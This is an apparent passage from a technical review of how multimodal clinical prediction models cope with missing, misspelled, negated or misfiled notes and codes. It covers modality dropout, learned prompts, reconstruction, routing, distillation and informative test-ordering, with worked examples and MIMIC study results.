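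Another option is to replace missing text with a placeholder, such as the sentence "There is no data available" that Ruan and colleagues used. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting early neurological deterioration*, used the word "Missing" in a model that predicts whether patients will get worse in the week after a stroke. The language model converts the placeholder into numbers like any other text, and training determines how those numbers affect the prediction. On the test patients, the AUROC was 0.771 with structured data and text, 0.720 with structured data alone and 0.679 with text alone. The test set had only about 128 patients, and these overall scores don't show how well the model did for patients with the placeholder.

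Developers can also use a mask, which leaves the absent note out of the calculation. If a network gives a weight of 0.5 to the note, 0.3 to the laboratory results and 0.2 to the codes, masking the note rescales the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Wu and Gupta (2026) apply the same idea to whole pathways through a network. They shut off every pathway that uses an absent type of data and reweight the rest, without retraining the model.

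*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* describes a network that generates a substitute for the missing type of data from the type that is present. The network learns a set of numbers that it uses to select relevant information from the available data. A substitute note can't contain facts about the patient that the measurements lack, and if the measurements are wrong, the substitute will probably repeat the error.

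### How a placeholder becomes a predictor

Patients without notes often differ from patients with notes, and a network can learn to use the difference. In the dataset used in *Learning Missing Modal Electronic Health Records with Unified Multi-modal Data Embedding* (2023), the main text is the chief complaint, a short statement of why the patient came to the emergency department. It exists only for patients who went there before intensive care, and between 44 and 59% of patients had none, depending on the prediction task and the part of the dataset. A placeholder for the missing text therefore shows how the patient reached intensive care.

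Suppose 15% of patients from the emergency department die, compared with 3% of those who arrive another way, such as after planned surgery. A model with no other information would learn to predict a 3% risk whenever it received the placeholder. If the connection to the emergency department's software then failed and 1,000 emergency patients had placeholders, the model would predict 30 deaths among them, but 150 would die. Structured data would reduce the error, but the placeholder would still lower every prediction.

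Some developers deliberately give the network this information. Liang and colleagues supply a list of 1s and 0s showing which modalities each patient has. In their MIMIC-IV experiments, they included the discharge summary and whether one was available even when predicting death, which risks label leakage.

Developers can check how much a model relies on the absence of notes by replacing notes in the test data with the placeholder for missing notes. If the average predicted risk changes sharply, a software failure that drops notes would make the model poorly calibrated, even if its ranking of patients changed little. Hiding notes at random during training weakens the link between the placeholder and the type of patient.

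### One wrong word or number

A model that counts words will treat "pnuemonia" as a new word or ignore it, so it misses the mention of pneumonia. Language models split words into shorter pieces and also use the surrounding text. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) gives these as the reasons large language models handle misspellings surprisingly well.

An intact code can usually make up for a misspelling, because the misspelling only removes evidence. A mistake that produces another valid term, such as "hypotension" (low blood pressure) for "hypertension", is more serious because it adds false evidence.

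*Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021) reports that changing at most one character or word per sample lowered the performance of clinical language models on all four text-processing tasks in the study. In *CancerLLM* (2024), Li, Zhan and colleagues report that their model generated exactly the right cancer diagnosis in 83.5% of cases with clean text, but in only 0.09% at a misspelling rate of 2% and 0.27% at a rate of 8%. Accuracy fell almost to zero at the lower rate and no further at the higher one, which suggests a problem with the test itself, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary typing mistakes.

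For risk prediction, the most informative evidence comes from behavioral tests, in which researchers change only one detail in a note and compare the predictions. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) used this method to study how clinical language models respond to patient characteristics such as gender.

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing a single detail in a patient's note, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120, using 1,001 patients in MIMIC-IV. The researchers made admission notes by removing everything about the intensive-care stay from the discharge summaries. They asked eight large language models, without training them for the task, to predict whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of the intensive-care stay would fall into. They repeated the test on short template notes that contained only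 personal details and vital signs.

| Average effect of changing one vital sign | Full notes | Short templates |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of death or survival changed | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Predicted range for length of stay changed | 3.4% | 29.0% |
| Estimated risk of death moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of a vital sign. This limits the harm from one wrong number, but a correct number showing a dangerous change may also have too little influence. The models varied widely on full notes, with one changing its prediction of death in 0.6% of cases and another in 15%.

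Stability isn't much of an advantage if the predictions are poor. The models averaged 62% accuracy when predicting death from the full notes. Only 7% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 93% accurate. A model trained on hospital outcomes might respond quite differently to the same changes.

### When the note and the code conflict

Mistakenly adding or deleting a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a note. This error will affect a language model that captures the meaning of the sentence more than a model that only counts words, because the word counts barely change.

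A patient has diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure, each correctly coded, but the physician's dictation software wrongly inserts "no" before "heart failure". Suppose, as before, that 10% of patients have heart failure, and that coders enter the code for 60% of patients who have it and 2% of those who don't. We also assume that the notes contain "no heart failure" for 2% of patients who have it and 40% of those who don't, and that errors in notes and codes are independent.

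Among 10,000 patients, 600 have both heart failure and the code for it, and 12 of those have a note that wrongly rules the disease out. Another 180 have the code but not the disease, and 72 of those have a note that correctly rules it out. So of the 84 patients who have the code and a note ruling out heart failure, 12 (14%) have the disease.

The table applies this to the invented model for the risk of death. In that model, a patient with diabetes and kidney disease has a 38% risk with heart failure and a 12% risk without it. Each predicted risk in the table is the average of those two figures, weighted by the probability of heart failure. The last row shows the opposite conflict, using the earlier figures for notes that mention the disease.

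| Heart failure code | What the note contains | Probability of heart failure | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Model doesn't read the note | 77% | 32% |
| Present | "No heart failure" | 14% | 16% |
| Absent | Model doesn't read the note | 4% | 13% |
| Absent | "Has heart failure" | 44% | 23% |

The hospital arranges a follow-up visit when the predicted risk is above 20%. This patient would correctly get a visit if the model used only the codes, but adding the false note lowers the predicted risk to 16%, so the patient doesn't get one. In the last row, a patient without heart failure would get an unnecessary visit because of a false mention, even though the code was correctly absent.

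The model's calculation is still right on average, because most patients with this combination of code and note don't have heart failure. If coders wrongly entered the code for 0.2% of patients without heart failure instead of 2%, the correct code would outweigh the note. The probability of heart failure would then be 63%, and the predicted risk would be 28%.

A trained model can learn how reliable each source was in past records, but it can't identify which one is wrong for a particular patient. If a new dictation system makes more negation errors, the model will still give the notes the same weight as before.

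### Old text and another patient's details

If a physician pastes an old drug list into today's note, a model will treat the list as current. Dated prescription records can counter this mistake by showing that the patient has stopped taking a drug. Diagnosis codes help less with outdated history, because an old code can stay in the record and match the old text.

Copying also affects training. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* shows that repeated text biases standard methods for finding words and topics that occur together. If one patient's notes repeat an unusual combination of symptoms twenty times, a program may wrongly identify it as a common pattern.

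A note filed under the wrong patient can introduce many errors at once and may still be internally consistent. Structured data can expose the mistake if the age, sex and diagnoses all disagree with the note. However, misfiled notes are probably too rare in training data for a network to learn to discount them. A simple program that compares the age and sex in the note with the patient's registration details may be a better safeguard.

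Even one wrong personal detail can change a prediction. When Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues changed only the gender or ethnicity in a note, the predicted range for length of stay changed in up to 23% of cases, depending on the model and the group.

### Typing errors and tone in medical questions

Many experiments on faulty text test language models that give medical advice or answer exam questions. Their results don't transfer directly to risk prediction, because a risk model learns from past outcomes how much weight to give each statement. A general language model answers without that training and may be more sensitive to how the question is worded.

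Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered posts from an online health forum and messages about cancer patients. They asked four language models whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. Typing errors changed the answer about managing at home in 7.0% of cases, about visiting a clinic in 3.1%, and about receiving a resource in 0.9%. These answers changed even though medical details such as drugs and previous diagnoses stayed the same. Dramatic or colloquial language had a larger effect, changing the advice about managing at home in 12.9% of cases.

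MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9% increase in advice to manage at home, but the paper's figures for changed advice include changes in both directions. For typing errors, the net shift toward advising patients to manage at home was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero.

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five language models with ten physicians. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority answer of three physicians who read the original text. GPT-4o was correct 91.7% of the time on the original text, but 10.1 percentage points less often when the researchers made the patient's language more emotional or colloquial.

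Rewriting a message can accidentally change its medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 to 14.2 points, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Selecting cases for the physicians' consistency favors them in this comparison, but the models' losses still show that wording can change their advice even when the physicians' majority answer stays the same. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more stable.

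### False claims and misleading evidence

A false statement can do more harm when it is worded confidently. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models medical exam questions and added a claim that other physicians had rejected the correct answer. The firm version said the physicians had "ruled out" the answer, while the hedged version said it "might not be" right. Firm wording lowered accuracy the most, and attributing the claim to experienced physicians lowered it further. GPT-4o was the most affected, while small models based on LLaMA 3 changed little and occasionally improved.

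In a separate test, Lim and colleagues removed one type of information from each question. Accuracy fell most when the physical examination or test results were missing from a standard set of exam questions, and when the patient's history was missing from a harder set. In a hospital, structured data can replace a laboratory result missing from a note, but it often can't replace the patient's account of the illness.

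Professional language can also make false claims harder to detect. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarizes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts, some using real discharge notes. Safety filters couldn't reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones written in familiar clinical language.

Decisive correct evidence doesn't always cancel misleading evidence. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 1,050 published cases. The models received one finding at a time and could either wait for more or choose one of ten diagnoses. In 318 cases, the researchers added a weak or strong version of a finding that favored a wrong diagnosis. For a patient with a fungal growth in the middle ear, for instance, they added a pressure test result that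 suggested trapped fluid.

When the misleading finding came early, the strong version reduced final accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. The difference was smallest for a model that usually answered too early with either version. When the finding came after the evidence that settled the diagnosis, the strong version still made models 3.9 to 17.9 points less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first at the end. A diagnosis code is usually weaker evidence than the biopsies and scans that settled these cases, so it may protect even less against a misleading finding.

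The inserted findings were compatible with the correct diagnosis, so the experiment tested how models weigh misleading facts, not whether they can recognize false ones. Feng and colleagues also built a control system that makes a model support its diagnosis with exact quotations from the patient's record. Across five models, it led to 72 to 82% fewer choices of the wrong diagnosis favored by the strong evidence. But an exact quotation shows only that a statement is in the record, so a false note could still pass the check.

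In another test, Feng and colleagues added either a repeat of an earlier finding or an irrelevant sentence, such as "The weather is sunny today." Neither addition contained new medical information, but the models' next responses differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4% of comparisons. Copied text may therefore affect a language model's answer even when the text is correct, although this comparison can't show whether the repetition or the irrelevant sentence caused the difference.

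### Damage to codes and notes together

No published experiment appears to damage both the codes and the notes of the same patients and compare a combined model with models that use only one source. Ruan and colleagues damaged only structured data, and Palo and colleagues damaged one modality at a time. MuteBench could remove structured data and text from the same patient, but it didn't compare the combined models with single-source models or add false statements. It is therefore unknown whether combining codes and notes still helps when both are damaged.

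The table gives the AUROC for identifying patients with a disease, calculated from the earlier invented rates. At first, coders enter 60% of the true codes, and the notes mention the disease for 85% of the patients who have it. Then half of these codes and half of these mentions disappear, while the rates of false codes and false mentions stay the same.

| Damage | Code alone | Note alone | Both |
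|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Half of each lost, independently | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Half of each lost, in the same patients | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the two sources are lost independently, the combined model's lead over the note-only model grows from 0.05 to 0.08, because many patients who lose one source keep the other. If the same patients lose both, the lead shrinks to 0.02. Ruth's diabetes is an example of the second case, because it appears in neither her codes nor her notes.

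## How are models trained to work with part of the record absent?

A network trained only on complete records can fail when a patient has no notes. Developers can prepare it by hiding some data during training, substituting for the missing data, or shutting off the parts of the network that need it. These methods address missing data, not wrong data, so a note that belongs to another patient does not trigger them.

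### Modality dropout

Modality dropout hides a whole modality, such as all of a patient's notes, at random during training:

1. Take a batch of training patients who have both measurements and notes.
2. With a set probability, such as 50%, replace one modality with whatever the network will receive when that modality is absent.
3. Predict each patient's outcome and adjust the network to reduce the error, as in ordinary training.
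4. Put the hidden data back and move on to the next batch.

The network is still trained to predict the patient's outcome. If it relied only on notes, it would make large errors whenever the notes were hidden, so it learns to use the measurements too.

In the invented model for the risk of death, hiding inputs during training improves the prediction when one input is missing but worsens it when both are present. Suppose the code and the note always agree about heart failure, which should add 1.5 to the score. Training hides the code in a quarter of cases and the note in another quarter, then picks the two weights that minimize the average squared error in the score, which are 0.9 each. The correct risk for a patient with all three diseases is 38%. If either the code or the note is missing, the model predicts 25%, compared with 22% if each weight were 0.75. If both are present, the weights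 add up to 1.8 and the model predicts 45%.

A neural network can avoid most of this disadvantage if it also receives a marker showing which input is hidden, because it can then learn a different rule for each case.

*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* compares dropout rates from 10 to 90% in a network that predicts death in intensive care, and finds that moderate to high rates work best. At low rates the network trains on too few incomplete records, and at very high rates it trains on too little complete data. The researchers trained each network to handle the loss of one particular modality, so a hospital that could lose either might need two versions.

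Another weakness of random hiding is that it teaches the network to treat missing data as unrelated to how ill a patient is, which may be wrong in a hospital.

### Learned prompts in place of the absent data

The same study combines modality dropout with prompts. In this context, a prompt is not a written instruction but a list of numbers that training adjusts. The network reads 17 kinds of measurement and up to five notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care. It turns each modality into a grid with one position per hour. If the measurements are absent, it proceeds as follows:

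1. A generative prompt holds 128 numbers for each hour. The network compares them with the grid for the notes and takes a weighted average of the best-matching entries. The result substitutes for the measurements.
2. A second set of prompts marks the substitute as generated and the notes as observed, so the network can treat them differently.
3. The two grids exchange information, and a third prompt indicates which modality is absent.
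4. A fourth prompt picks out the most relevant hours, and the network makes its prediction from those.

The researchers describe no step that compares the substitute with real measurements, so the patient's outcome appears to be the only training signal. The substitute therefore has to improve the prediction but doesn't have to resemble the missing heart rates or blood pressures.

The table gives the AUPRC for predicting death. In the first two rows, the rivals are models designed for that one modality.

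| Data available | MIMIC-III: best rival | MIMIC-III: with prompts | MIMIC-IV: best rival | MIMIC-IV: with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.496 | 0.503 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Notes only | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.438 | 0.451 |
| Both | not reported | not reported | 0.577 | 0.559 |

The prompts helped more when only notes were available. With only measurements from MIMIC-IV, a competing model had a higher AUROC and F1 score. The researchers conclude that rebuilding measurements from notes is steadier than rebuilding notes from measurements. This is plausible because a note often mentions a low blood pressure, while a series of blood pressures can't show that a patient's cancer has spread. But they inferred this from the size of the gains over competing models, without checking how well the rebuilt data matched the real data in either case. The gains with notes may have been larger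 because the competing models that used only notes were weaker.

Much of the benefit seems to come from marking which data are missing. With only notes from MIMIC-III, the network had an AUPRC of 0.538 without any prompts. Adding only the generative prompt, or only the markers for observed and generated data, raised it to 0.557. Using all four kinds of prompt raised it to 0.585. Removing the generative prompt from the full set lowered the AUPRC by 0.026, more than removing any other, so the generated substitute did contribute. The researchers do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

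Training a model to handle absent data can also make its predictions from complete records worse. When both modalities were present, the prompt network's AUPRC was 0.018 lower than that of the network it was built on, although its F1 score was higher.

### Rebuilding one modality from another

Reconstruction adds a second training signal. For patients whose records contain both modalities, the network estimates one from the other, and training penalizes the difference between the estimate and the real data.

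Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction*, use this approach in a network called HealthPoint. It treats each observation, such as a note or a set of vital signs, as a point with four coordinates: its content, time, modality and patient. The network then works in stages:

1. It combines points within each modality, then across a patient's modalities, then across different patients in the same batch.
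2. It makes two estimates of each modality, one from the patient's other data and one from the other patients, and adds them together.
3. If the patient has that modality, training penalizes the squared distance between the combined estimate and the network's representation of the real data. If not, the estimate takes its place.
4. The network makes separate predictions from single modalities, from the patient's combined data, and from the data enriched by other patients. It keeps the most confident one.

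Penalizing squared distance pushes estimates toward the average. Suppose half of the patients with certain vital signs have notes describing pneumonia, and the other half have notes describing heart failure. The estimate with the smallest expected error lies halfway between the two and matches neither.

HealthPoint used other patients' data and processed MIMIC-III patients in batches of 32, so a patient's predicted risk could depend on who else was in the batch. Choosing the most confident prediction is also risky, because a false note can produce a confident prediction.

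Li and colleagues compared HealthPoint with 14 other methods for predicting death in hospital. In MIMIC-III, 56% of the 25,172 training patients already lacked either their measurements or their notes. The researchers removed more data until 75% and then 90% of the training patients were incomplete. They had also deleted half of the outcome labels. The table gives the scores of four methods on a scale of 0 to 100.

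| Method | Treatment of an absent modality | AUROC at 56% | AUROC at 90% | AUPRC at 56% | AUPRC at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPoint | Rebuilds it from the patient's other data and from other patients | 92.1 | 91.8 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| FlexCare | Ignores it | 91.6 | 91.5 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| MIPM | Not designed for absent modalities | 91.6 | 91.6 | 67.2 | 65.9 |
| RedCore | Rebuilds it from the patient's other data | 91.7 | 91.0 | 67.2 | 62.4 |

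RedCore's AUROC fell by 0.7 points and its AUPRC by 4.8, so it probably got worse mainly at ranking the patients it scored as highest risk.

The likely cause is a shortage of examples. A network can learn to rebuild notes from measurements only by training on patients who have both, and the number of training patients with complete records fell from 10,958 to 2,517. Diffmv, which also rebuilds a modality from the patient's other data, had the second-largest loss of AUPRC among the eight methods tested at every rate.

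The experiment measures how well each method learns from incomplete past records. It doesn't show what would happen if more current patients lacked notes, because the share of test patients with incomplete records stayed at 55%. The published counts also conflict about which modality was usually absent, listing mostly missing notes in the training set but mostly missing measurements in the test set. A column may be mislabeled, but the conflict makes it harder to apply the results to either missing notes or missing measurements.

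When Li and colleagues restored all the outcome labels, HealthPoint's lead in AUPRC almost disappeared. HealthPoint scored 70.0, compared with 69.9 for FlexCare, 69.4 for MIPM and 68.1 for RedCore. Much of its earlier advantage therefore came from handling scarce labels rather than absent modalities. MIPM also scored higher than RedCore, although RedCore was designed for absent modalities and MIPM was not.

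A second test, on MIMIC-IV, is less informative about early prediction because the network predicted death at the end of the hospital stay. All 15 methods had an AUROC between 96.9 and 98.0.

### Shutting off routes through the network

Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, avoid substitutes. Their network reads structured data, notes and chest X-rays from intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV and sends them along ten routes. Three routes carry one modality each, six carry ordered pairs (such as notes interpreted in light of the structured data), and one combines all three modalities. For each patient, the network calculates how strongly each route is active and what share of the prediction it should contribute.

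If the notes are absent, the network shuts off the six routes that use them and rescales the shares of the other four, without retraining. But Hooman and colleagues trained the network to predict outcomes using only patients with all three modalities, so the remaining four routes were never trained to predict without the other six.

| Data available | AUROC, death | Average AUROC, 25 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
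| Structured data, notes and X-rays | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Structured data and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Structured data and X-rays | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Structured data only | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes only | 0.71 | 0.69 |

When the notes were absent, the network predicted death better from structured data alone (0.76) than from structured data and X-rays (0.70). Rescaling may give too much weight to routes that were useful only alongside the missing ones. Modality dropout might correct this by training the remaining routes to work without the others.

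Results for individual diagnoses suggest where structured data can replace notes. For four metabolic conditions, including two categories of diabetes, removing the notes lowered the average F1 score only from 0.52 to 0.51. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, removing them lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.12. Removing the X-rays instead lowered it only to 0.60, even though the network had put 40% of its weight for this diagnosis on a route that combined chest X-rays with notes. Hooman and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a shortcut based on particular words in the notes, a kind of dependence that separate routes make easier to find.

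Hooman and colleagues kept the structured data in every two-modality test, reasoning that intensive-care units always have these data. The tests therefore provide little evidence on whether notes can compensate for damaged codes.

### Training with notes for use without them

Sometimes developers have notes for training but know the finished model won't receive any, perhaps because of privacy rules or incompatible software. They can use knowledge distillation, training a model that doesn't receive notes (the student) to imitate the predictions of one that does (the teacher).

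Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Training to Unimodal Deployment*, tried this on records of 3,466 children at Duke University's health system. Half had diagnosis codes for delayed speech, and the other half were matched children without such a diagnosis. The method has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to identify the children with delayed speech from the notes.
2. Give the student only demographic details, diagnosis codes and procedure codes. Training moves its representation of each child closer to the representation of that child's note, and further from those of other children's notes.
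3. Training also moves the student's probability for each child toward the teacher's.

For the third step, Wang and colleagues measure the disagreement between the teacher's probability *t* and the student's probability *s* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

disagreement = *t* × ln(*t*/*s*) + (1 − *t*) × ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*))

If the teacher's probability is 0.9 and the student's is 0.6, the disagreement is 0.23. It falls to 0.04 if the student's probability rises to 0.8, and to zero if the two probabilities are equal.

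On 694 test children, the student had an AUROC of 0.705 (95% CI 0.668 to 0.743), compared with 0.656 (95% CI 0.616 to 0.692) for a model trained on structured data alone. The intervals overlap, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference. With notes available, the AUROC was 0.985, so the student closed only about 15% of the gap.

The result with notes is probably so high because each note came from the visit at which a clinician first diagnosed the delay, and so may well have described it. The task was to identify a known condition rather than predict a future one, and the gain from notes might differ for a prediction such as readmission.

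Distillation can't protect a patient whose code is missing, because the student model makes the same prediction for two children with identical structured data, whatever their notes contain. Distillation can only improve how the model uses the codes it receives.

### A simple baseline

In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) question whether elaborate multimodal methods are worth their added complexity. They reimplemented 19 published methods and compared them with a simple baseline on nine datasets. Four contain health data, and five contain video clips of people expressing emotions or opinions.

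The baseline converts each modality into same-length lists of numbers and passes them to a transformer, masking any absent modality. It uses no generated substitutes, special routes or extra training signals.

A method can outperform others because its developers spent more effort tuning its settings, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. None of the papers that Rheude and colleagues surveyed reported tuning these settings systematically, and none reported a test of statistical significance. Rheude and colleagues tuned the baseline with 500 trial runs. They started each other method from the baseline's best settings and used 100 more runs to tune the settings specific to that method.

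No method reliably beat the baseline across the datasets. Coupled Mamba, the strongest, had an estimated 30% chance of beating it by more than one percentage point on a new dataset, and a 67% chance of being practically equal. The conclusion depends partly on what counts as a meaningful gain, because Coupled Mamba's chance of being better rises to 64% if the threshold is half a point.

Rheude and colleagues compared the baseline with three specialized methods at several rates of missing modalities. They used 10,345 samples from intensive-care patients, with laboratory results, chest X-rays and heart tracings. All four methods performed similarly. The baseline had a reported AUROC of 0.626 on this dataset, and IMDer, which generates the missing data, had 0.627. ShaSpec and MMP, a prompt-based method, both had 0.582, but their results varied widely between test runs. IMDer took about 14 times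 as long to train as the baseline.

UK Biobank, a long-term health study, has naturally occurring gaps in its data. Researchers used it to predict death within ten years for 488,131 people, with up to 23 kinds of data per person. Combining the data raised the AUROC from 0.756 for the best single kind to about 0.80, but the three specialized methods for handling gaps did no better than the baseline.

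### How far does the criticism reach?

The baseline already handles absent data, because it uses a mask and is trained on incomplete records. The results therefore suggest that these two steps are often enough, not that developers can ignore missing data.

The specialized methods also had little chance to succeed in the intensive-care test. X-rays alone gave an AUROC of 0.645, laboratory results 0.560, and heart tracings 0.496, which is no better than guessing. If the X-ray is absent, no method can recover much of its information from the other two. Notes and codes overlap more, so a substitute for either one might work better, but the test included no clinical notes. In MuteBench, by contrast, ShaSpec clearly outperformed two other models of similar size on two datasets when half of the data were missing.

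The tuning may have favored the baseline, since the other methods reused settings that had worked well for it. Rheude and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and when they tuned one method, AUG, almost entirely from scratch, their conclusion about it didn't change. They didn't repeat this check for the methods designed for absent modalities, and their study excluded mixture-of-experts models.

Their criticism of how researchers test such methods is more convincing. Under IMDer's public instructions, users first train the network on complete data, then continue training on the same dataset with modalities removed, so the network has already learned from the data that are supposed to be missing. Rheude and colleagues instead decided before training which modalities each patient would lack, and kept those data hidden throughout.

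Modality dropout can cause the same problem in a test, because it hides a patient's notes in one batch and may show them in the next. It is a sensible way to train on complete records, but it doesn't simulate a hospital whose past patients never had notes.

Other flaws can cause errors much larger than the gains researchers report. On a dataset of actors expressing emotions, the published code for two methods placed the same actors in the training and test data and selected the final model by its test score. When Rheude and colleagues corrected both faults, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 67.3% for one method and from 76.6% to 65.9% for the other. The prompt method's gains in AUPRC were between 0.005 and 0.025. On MIMIC-III, its developers took the competing models' scores from an earlier paper instead of tuning and running those models themselves, so unequal tuning could explain some of the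 difference.

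## What if the gaps depend on how ill or how well served a patient is?

Gaps in real records often depend on how ill the patient is, whereas modality dropout and most stress tests remove data at random. Clinicians order more tests and write more notes for patients who worry them, while people who can't get or afford care may have short records however ill they are.

### Sicker patients have fuller records

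*Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) covers 297,861 participants in All of Us, the US database that also supplied the dementia records. About 11% of them later developed functional impairment. Albumin results were missing for 32.1% of the people who developed impairment and 51.4% of those who didn't. Hemoglobin results were missing for 21.3% and 37.0%, respectively. The researchers attribute the difference to closer monitoring of people whose health was declining.

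About 49% of participants in the two groups combined lacked an albumin result. A stress test that deleted results at random to reach that rate would leave about the same share missing in each group. It would remove too many results from the people who went on to decline, and whether someone had been tested would no longer help predict decline.

### How "no test ordered" becomes a sign of health

Suppose a hospital admits 200 severely ill patients, of whom 40% die, and 800 mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die. Physicians order a lactate test, which can show that tissues lack oxygen, for 160 of the severe cases and 40 of the mild ones. Among the 200 tested patients, 66 die (33%). Among the 800 untested patients, 54 die (about 7%). A model whose only input is whether a physician ordered the test will predict these two risks.

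The table shows what happens if the hospital later halves its testing in both groups, or starts testing everyone. The patients and their death rates stay the same.

| Ordering habit | Lactate test | Patients | Deaths predicted | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Ordered | 200 | 66 | 66 |
| As in training | Not ordered | 800 | 54 | 54 |
| Half as many tests | Ordered | 100 | 33 | 33 |
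| Half as many tests | Not ordered | 900 | 61 | 87 |
| Everyone tested | Ordered | 1,000 | 330 | 120 |

When physicians test fewer patients, the model underestimates the risk of the untested patients, because more of them are severely ill. When physicians test everyone, it predicts almost three times as many deaths as occur and gives every patient the same risk, so its AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.50. A model that also used the lactate results would probably make smaller errors, but it would still have been trained on patients whom physicians had chosen to test.

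### Should a model use absence as a predictor?

The case for doing so is that an order reflects a clinician's judgment, some of which may appear nowhere else in the structured data. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, cite an earlier study in which, for most of the common laboratory tests, the presence and timing of an order predicted three-year survival regardless of the test result. They also cite CONCERN, a warning system that predicts deterioration from how nurses document their patients and that was tested in a randomized trial at several sites. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* adds that a model trained on routine records will receive the same kind of data in use, including the gaps.

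That last argument holds only while physicians' test-ordering habits stay the same. A model that relies on test orders may also give physicians little new information, because the orders already reflect what they suspect. And it may predict a low risk for someone who wasn't tested because they couldn't afford the visit.

Shahin and colleagues prove that when the decision to order a test depends on what the test measures, ordinary records don't let developers separate what the result shows about the patient's body from what the order shows about the physician's judgment. In the example, 800 patients have no lactate result. The records could look the same whether 50 or 200 of them had high lactate, so nobody can calculate how well lactate itself would have predicted their deaths. Leaving out the missing-value indicator doesn't remove the information about ordering if developers fill the blanks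 with a code such as −1, because −1 appears exactly when nobody performed the test.

Comparing hospitals doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose patients with identical records are a mixture of severe and mild cases, with the same death rates as before. If 20% are severe at one hospital and 50% at another, 12% of these patients die at the first and 22.5% at the second, although the disease works identically at both. A worked example by Shahin and colleagues produces a difference of 9.6 percentage points in the same way. They recommend using measurements taken on every patient, where these exist, and running experiments that vary who gets tested.

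The proof is about whether analysts can separate the two kinds of information, not whether a model that uses both predicts well. A hospital with stable ordering rules could reasonably use missing tests as a predictor, as long as it watched for changes in how often clinicians order each test.

### A framework that learns from the pattern of gaps

Liang and colleagues, who tell their network which modalities each patient has, first released their framework in September 2025. It reads structured data, chest X-rays, discharge summaries and radiology reports from MIMIC-IV. In the revised version, it works as follows:

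1. A separate model for each modality makes preliminary predictions from that modality.
2. A small network turns the pattern of available data, such as 1, 0, 1, 1 for a patient with no X-ray, into a list of numbers. Training requires this list to hold enough information to identify the pattern.
3. The list determines how strongly each available modality counts. A mask removes the absent ones, and an attention network combines the rest.
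4. During training, the network hides an available modality and reconstructs its representation from the others. The penalty is 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original, which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
5. After training, a "rectifier" corrects the bias that remains for each pattern.

The rectifier uses patients held back from training:

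correction = average of (actual outcome − predicted risk) among patients with the same pattern

In an invented example from the paper, the outcome is whether a patient returns to hospital. Patients with only structured data return 8 percentage points more often than predicted, so the rectifier raises a new patient's predicted risk from 30% to 38%. It does not apply corrections below a threshold, which is 5 points in the example.

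Liang and colleagues interpret the correction as a treatment effect, reasoning that decisions to collect data go together with decisions about care. But the same correction would appear if the pattern only identified sicker patients, so it isn't evidence that ordering an X-ray changes patients' outcomes.

### Two versions with different results

Liang and colleagues presented the framework at a conference in November 2025 and later posted a revision with a different group of patients and much lower scores for two of the three outcomes.

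| | Conference version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20,000 adults with a single intensive-care stay | 20,000 adults discharged alive from their first recorded hospital admission |
| With a discharge summary | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| With a radiology report | 85.0% | 64.0% |
| With a chest X-ray | 26.1% | 6.8% |
| AUROC, readmission within 30 days | 0.866 | 0.773 |
| AUROC, intensive care within 90 days of discharge | 0.982 | 0.868 |
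| AUROC, death | 0.947 (in hospital) | 0.957 (within 90 days of discharge) |
| Lead over best rival, readmission | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| Lead over best rival, intensive care | 0.114 | 0.023 |

The researchers also replaced several of the models that process each modality, trained them on up to 170,588 additional patients, and dropped one of the training signals. Because they made these changes together, the comparison can't show which one lowered the scores.

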